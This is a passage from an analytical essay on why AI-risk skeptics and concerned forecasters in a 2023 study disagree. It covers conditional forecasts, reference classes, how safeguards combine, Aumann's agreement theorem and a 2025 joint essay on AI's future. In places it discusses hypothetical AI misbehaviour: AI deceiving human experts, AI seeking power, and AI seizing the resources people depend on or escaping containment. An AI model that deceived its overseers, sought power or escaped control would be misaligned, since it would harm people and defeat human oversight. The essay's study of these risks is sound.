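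Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far success in forecasting 2030 should increase trust in a group's estimate for 2100. That plausibly depends on which argument the result tests. The AI results since 2022 weaken the claim that 2100 is too soon for dangerous AI, and anyone whose low estimate rests mainly on that claim should raise their estimate. The results provide very little evidence about whether an advanced AI would want to harm people, or whether it could kill everyone if it tried.

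## Separating evidence from worldview

If the two sides of the 2023 study agreed about what will happen by 2030, most of their disagreement about catastrophe would remain. Replacing each person's P(C) with the other side's, while keeping that person's conditional forecasts, P(U given C) and P(U given not C), shows roughly how much. The part of the gap that closes came from different forecasts of C, and the rest came from different views of what would follow.

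### Swapping one forecast

On the replication question, the skeptics gave a median P(C) of 1% and the concerned group 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics' median estimate of U would be 1.00% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no". The weighted-average rule gives their overall estimate, here with their own P(C) and then with the concerned group's:

- 0.01 × 1.00% + 0.99 × 0.10% = 0.109%
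- 0.25 × 1.00% + 0.75 × 0.10% = 0.325%

The concerned group's medians, 25% after a "yes" and 22.8% after a "no", give an overall estimate of 23.3%. If both groups put P(C) at 25%, the gap between them would shrink by about 1%, from 23.2 percentage points to 23.0.

The same change looks much larger in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where going from 0.1% to 0.3% is as big a step as going from 25% to 50%. On this scale, the increase in the skeptics' estimate would close about a fifth of the gap. If both groups used the skeptics' 1% forecast instead, the concerned group's estimate would fall from 23.3% to 22.8%, closing 2.3% of the gap in percentage points and 0.5% in log-odds. Different forecasts of replication therefore account for between 0.5% and about a fifth of the disagreement, depending on the scale and on whose forecast both groups adopt.

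Each of these medians may come from a different person, so the table shows the same swap for three real pairs. Yael and Blake's expected convergence on the replication question was the median of all 121 pairs. The last column shows how many percentage points of the gap close if only that person adopts the other's P(C).

| Person and question | P(C) | P(U) now | P(U) with the other's P(C) | Gap closed |
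|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned), replication | 31.5% | 22.9% | 21.1% | 8% |
| Blake (skeptic), replication | 15% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.02% |
| Riley (concerned), replication | 55% | 30% | 24.0% | 21% |
| Flint (skeptic), replication | 1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Pascal (concerned), AI writes better AI | 75% | 9% | 6.4% | 29% |
| Ash (skeptic), AI writes better AI | 10% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.2% |

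In every pair, the worried person's estimate of U would fall noticeably if they adopted the skeptic's probability of a "yes", while the skeptic's estimate would hardly change if they adopted the worried person's. Blake's estimate of U is 0.22% after a "yes" and 0.196% after a "no", so Blake's probability of a "yes" barely affects the overall estimate. Yael's corresponding figures are 30.5% and 19.4%. If Blake kept a 15% probability of a "yes" but adopted Yael's conditional forecasts, Blake's overall estimate would rise from 0.2% to 21%.

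### Why the remainder is not all worldview

Conditional forecasts include forecasts of later events, so they can reflect differences over evidence as well as worldview, and P(C) does not capture the whole evidential component. Suppose Vera and Tom agree about everything up to 2030. Vera gives a 60% chance that AI will surpass people in every field by 2045, and Tom gives 5%. Both think catastrophe has a 30% chance if this happens and no chance otherwise. Vera's estimate of U is then 18% and Tom's is 1.5%. Swapping their forecasts for 2030 would close none of this gap, even though they disagree only about an observable event and will agree about it by 2045.

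The real groups also disagreed about events well after 2030, such as how soon AI will far surpass people, whether it will develop goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will stay difficult, and how well society will respond. With a late enough deadline, everything becomes observable, including U itself, so the size of the worldview component depends on how long one is willing to wait for evidence. For someone who must decide before 2030 what to do, it matters little whether the remaining disagreement comes from worldview or from forecasts for 2045, because no observation will settle either in time.

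The swap can also count a difference in worldview as a difference in evidence, because it sorts disagreements by when observation could settle them, which may have little to do with their cause. In 2023, the two groups had access to the same test results, but one put the chance of replication at 1% and the other at 25%. They probably differed partly because the skeptics expected slow change in general.

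It also holds the conditional forecasts fixed, though real people might revise theirs. If Blake came to expect replication as strongly as Yael does, Blake would presumably have learned something that changed the conditional forecasts too. There was a hint of this in the interviews with conditional trees, where the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk rose about tenfold when they supposed that four alarming events had all happened. A series of surprises might therefore remove much of the disagreement that looks like a difference in worldview when people consider one question at a time.

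Molly (2025) suggests a fuller swap in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, the LessWrong version of the essay about Arjun and Bernice. Each person fills in the other's whole tree of questions with their own probabilities. They can then see whether they disagree about how likely the events are, how much each event matters, or how the events are correlated. They may also find that they think in different "primitives" (the basic concepts from which people build their picture of a subject), a difference that doesn't show up in P(C).

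### Slow change or the fate of other species

Both groups in the 2023 study accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would survive alongside something smarter than they are.

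The skeptics' case starts from the premise that large changes usually take a long time. People have to develop a technology, deploy it and get used to it, and they tend to keep old tools longer than forecasters expect. One skeptic, James, thought it would take longer than people think to build an AI more capable than humans, then some time for it to become misaligned, and then a long time for it to try to kill everyone. James would have given a substantially different estimate for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

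The concerned group could answer that these precedents all come from a world in which humans were the most capable species. They preferred to start from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Wesley, a concerned participant, argued more modestly that nobody should start out extremely confident when reference classes conflict. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a forecaster thinks the comparison with other species implies a 50% chance of extinction and every other comparison implies none, giving the first comparison a weight of just 2% produces an estimate of 1%. To stay at 0.1%, the forecaster can give it a weight of only 0.2%.

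A skeptic can object that 50% is far too high, because the comparison applies only once AI is far more capable than people, which many skeptics didn't expect this century, and because humans have left many species alive. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to kill every cockroach on Earth. The concerned participants thought AI could cause extinction without trying to kill everyone. Xander and Riley expected an AI with other goals to take the energy and materials that people depend on, so people would die largely as a side effect.

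Evidence can affect even this part of a worldview, as it did for the concerned participant who lowered an estimate after learning more about past extinctions.

### Steps to catastrophe and steps to safety

Both groups also believed that long chains of specific events are unlikely, but the skeptics applied this to extinction and the concerned group applied it to survival. Teshi, a concerned participant, described the skeptics' reasoning as "default-success", in which extinction requires A, B, C and D, and multiplying their probabilities gives a low number. Teshi's own reasoning was "default-failure", in which survival is unlikely because it requires X, Y and Z. Three skeptics named the long chain of events needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other side.

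The two approaches can give very different answers even when people agree on every individual probability. Suppose three independent safeguards each have a 60% chance of working: developers align their systems, governments stop the dangerous ones, and other AI systems contain any that escape.

- If all three must work, the chance of safety is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%, and the chance of catastrophe is 78.4%.
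- If any one is enough, catastrophe requires all three to fail, and its chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%.

The dispute is partly about how safeguards combine. The skeptics expected society to have several chances to notice harm and respond. Stella, a concerned participant, gave another argument for the skeptics' side. If AI progresses smoothly, the most capable system will face many others that are nearly as capable and have their own reasons to stop it from doing things like hacking into military computers.

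Stella was still worried, because someone will eventually give a highly intelligent system an unlimited goal, and a system that is safe only because its makers limited it may be unable to stop that one. The danger can also return after a failed attempt. A chain of four steps, each with a 20% chance, has a 0.16% chance of finishing. If the chain could restart every year for 77 years, the chance of it finishing at least once would be about 12%.

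Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps is sound only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and if the series covers every route to the outcome. Skeptics are likely to leave out routes that nobody has thought of, while the concerned group is likely to leave out ways of recovering. A person's choice of steps may reflect their worldview, but whether one safeguard can make up for another's failure is an empirical question.

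### Theory and demonstrations

The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Blake thought that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory is firmly based on something like mathematics. Some concerned participants accepted part of this. When asked for the skeptics' best arguments, Stella wrote that the case for existential risk often relies on long reasoning without direct evidence and on vague concepts such as "intelligence", and that such arguments are often wrong.

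Theoretical arguments can also support either side. The concerned group used instrumental convergence to argue that AI would seek power. Dean, who argued on the skeptics' side, reasoned that deception requires extra effort and complexity, so a deceptive system would probably perform worse than an honest one. Both arguments are plausible, and it is hard to know which effect is larger without experiments.

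Wesley replied that the central argument is short: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. Demonstrations are also limited, because nobody can observe an extinction and then prepare for it. Anyone who waits for evidence has to accept less conclusive evidence, and say in advance what it would be.

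The skeptics said what would change their estimates, but not every demonstration would change them much. A "yes" on the replication question would multiply their median estimate by ten. A "yes" on whether a leading AI model can deceive human experts over a sustained period would matter much less. The median skeptic by VOI on that question, Blake, would rise only from 0.20% to 0.22%, while the median concerned participant, Zoe, would fall from 21% to 18%. The concerned group already expected AI to become capable of this, so they would learn little from seeing it, and some thought that catching it by 2030 would be good news.

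### Whose judgement to trust

Each group expected to learn much more if its own peers changed their minds than if people on the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues take this distrust of the other side's reasoning as evidence that the disagreement goes beyond facts about AI.

*Big bang, low bar* argues that risk managers often have to rely on contested probabilities based on experts' judgement, so they need to lean on the expertise of those who are concerned. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after managers had set aside warnings from Roger Boisjoly and other engineers. As with AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on.

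The comparison is useful but rather selective, because people remember Challenger as a warning that came true. Blake mentioned the Y2K scare, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, as a predicted disaster that mostly didn't happen. That example is imperfect too, because programmers had spent years fixing the fault. Boisjoly and his colleagues had also seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, whereas no one has a record of near-extinctions to examine.

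Each group's preferred authorities are probably biased. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become alignment researchers, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than it seems. Blake added that these researchers spend too much time among people who think alike. Superforecasters earned their records on questions with short deadlines, where predicting little change is usually right.

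### Are these general worldviews?

Rosenberg and colleagues describe these differences as going beyond AI, but they observed the participants only in a debate about AI. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that nobody knows whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on most subjects. If the group trusts such arguments only on AI risk, its members may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

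Another reader thought the debate itself might produce the difference, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs theory to explain it. The first reader accepted this but didn't think it helped the concerned group, since a position that is hard to argue for is usually less likely to be true. The first reader also suggested that people who know academic philosophy may be harder to persuade because they have seen many convincing arguments fail to produce agreement.

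The participants' arguments partly support the second reader. Concerned participants used precedents when they had them, such as the fate of large mammals, and two of them extrapolated trends in computing power and language-model performance. Skeptics also sometimes used theory, as Dean did on deception. We would expect less overlap if each side had a fixed style of reasoning.

A reader's comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that a similar divide exists among machine-learning researchers. The commenter thinks many of them have a "conservative epistemology", meaning they doubt abstract arguments can support strong conclusions without more direct data. The superforecasters' cautious forecasts on green technology in the 2022 tournament also suggest that they expect slow change outside AI too, though this evidence covers only two subjects.

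The Forecasting Research Institute wants to test whether the groups also differ in how much they trust theory in other debates, and whether that difference depends on professional training or personality. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. A good test would ask the same people about several unrelated disputes, including some where precedent supports the alarming answer.

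The two groups also weren't uniform. When asked how a year of world economic growth above 15% would affect the risk, five members of each group thought it would be higher. Six concerned participants and two skeptics thought it would be lower, and four skeptics expected no difference. Two people with opposite estimates of catastrophe could therefore agree on how to read such growth. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) warns against sorting people into two camps in a related dispute, between those who worry about AI's present social harms and those who worry about losing control of it. It describes disagreement within both camps, along many separate lines. In the 2023 study, the researchers chose people for their high or low estimates, so the appearance of two opposed worldviews is partly a product of the design.

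### Why ideal reasoners would agree

A theorem by Robert Aumann implies that a stalemate like this couldn't happen among ideal reasoners. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational people must agree on a probability if they have identical priors and common knowledge of each other's estimates and rationality. A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing any evidence. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

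For example, Mia and Leo both start by giving U a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9. Mia then privately sees evidence that is three times as likely if U is true, which raises her estimate to 25%. Leo sees separate evidence that is three times as likely if U is false, which lowers his to 3.6%. When they share their new estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is because they know the other's starting estimate. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so both return to 10% without describing what they saw.

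Now suppose Mia started at 25% and Leo at 0.1%. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if U is true would take Mia to 97% but Leo only to 9%. As long as they agree on the strength of each piece of evidence, the gap between them in log-odds never changes. Very strong evidence can push both estimates close to 0% or 100%, but telling each other their estimates can't bring those estimates closer.

In the theorem, a prior also includes how likely a person thinks each observation would be if catastrophe were coming. The two groups differed on this too. The skeptics' medians imply that AI able to replicate is about nine times as likely in a world that will suffer a catastrophe as in one that won't, while the concerned group's medians imply it is only 1.1 times as likely. A prior in this broad sense also includes a person's choice of reference class and how much they trust theory. The theorem thus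 gives the worldview component a fairly precise meaning, which is the disagreement that remains after rational people with different priors share all their evidence.

The participants in the 2023 study discussed their estimates for eight weeks, and their estimates still differed widely, so at least one of the theorem's conditions didn't hold. The obvious explanation is that they had different priors, and *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. The participants may also have fallen short of ideal rationality, or doubted that the other side was rational. Scholars in other adversarial collaborations fall short of the ideal too. When Isch and colleagues asked them whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

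One argument for each side to move towards the other is that a prior picked up from one's profession or friends deserves no special trust. But the halfway point depends on how the forecasts are averaged. The ordinary average of 25% and 0.1% is about 13%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.8%.

### Common ground between two views of AI's future

In 2025, people with opposing views of AI's future tried again to find cruxes. *AI 2027*, published that April, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will spread gradually, as the effects of electricity and the internet did. In July, an author from each side and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term,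 and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two sides published in Asterisk in November.

The essay's 11 points of agreement largely depend on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. They think AI could match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet might still fail in 2029 at simple tasks like booking a flight. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that independent auditors should examine the most advanced systems.

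Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about when strong AGI will arrive and what would hold it back. In their joint essay, the three participants from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies can't build strong AGI in a laboratory because it would need long experience of the real world, which limits the pace of development. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

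This fits the 2023 finding that questions about the next few years explain little of the disagreement. It also means that record benchmark scores or failures at everyday tasks shouldn't change either side's views much, because both sides expected them. The comparison is limited, however, because the essay is about how fast and how much AI will change the world, and neither side gives a probability of catastrophe in it.

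*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, offers an explanation for the lack of cruxes. They describe a worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, and predictions that all reinforce each other. Someone who combines half of one worldview with half of another may end up with an inconsistent view. They also think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong about everything than about a few details. If so, considering the elements of a worldview one at a time, or replacing a single forecast, gives an incomplete picture.

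The two sides name different cruxes. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and the resulting systems to overcome the limits they describe. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-improvement isn't a crux for them, because a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as the time organisations need to adapt.

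But the joint essay in Asterisk quotes them as saying that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. That makes self-improvement a crux for them, even if they think it unlikely to matter. They may mean that it would change their view only a little, but they haven't published a conditional forecast that would show how much.

Other parts of their view are easier to test. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. An AI model drew level with superforecasters on one benchmark in July 2026, which is consistent with the prediction, but much further improvement would contradict it. According to a reader's comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked without special setup in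 2025 or 2026. That deadline is close, though people could easily disagree about how general and reliable an assistant has to be to count.

Both sides said in November 2025 that they were still working together on ways to tell which future is coming. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, have since proposed testing AI on real-world tasks. Narayanan is one of the 18 authors, but nobody from *AI 2027* is. Only one side has therefore helped decide what the tests should measure, though the results could still be informative.
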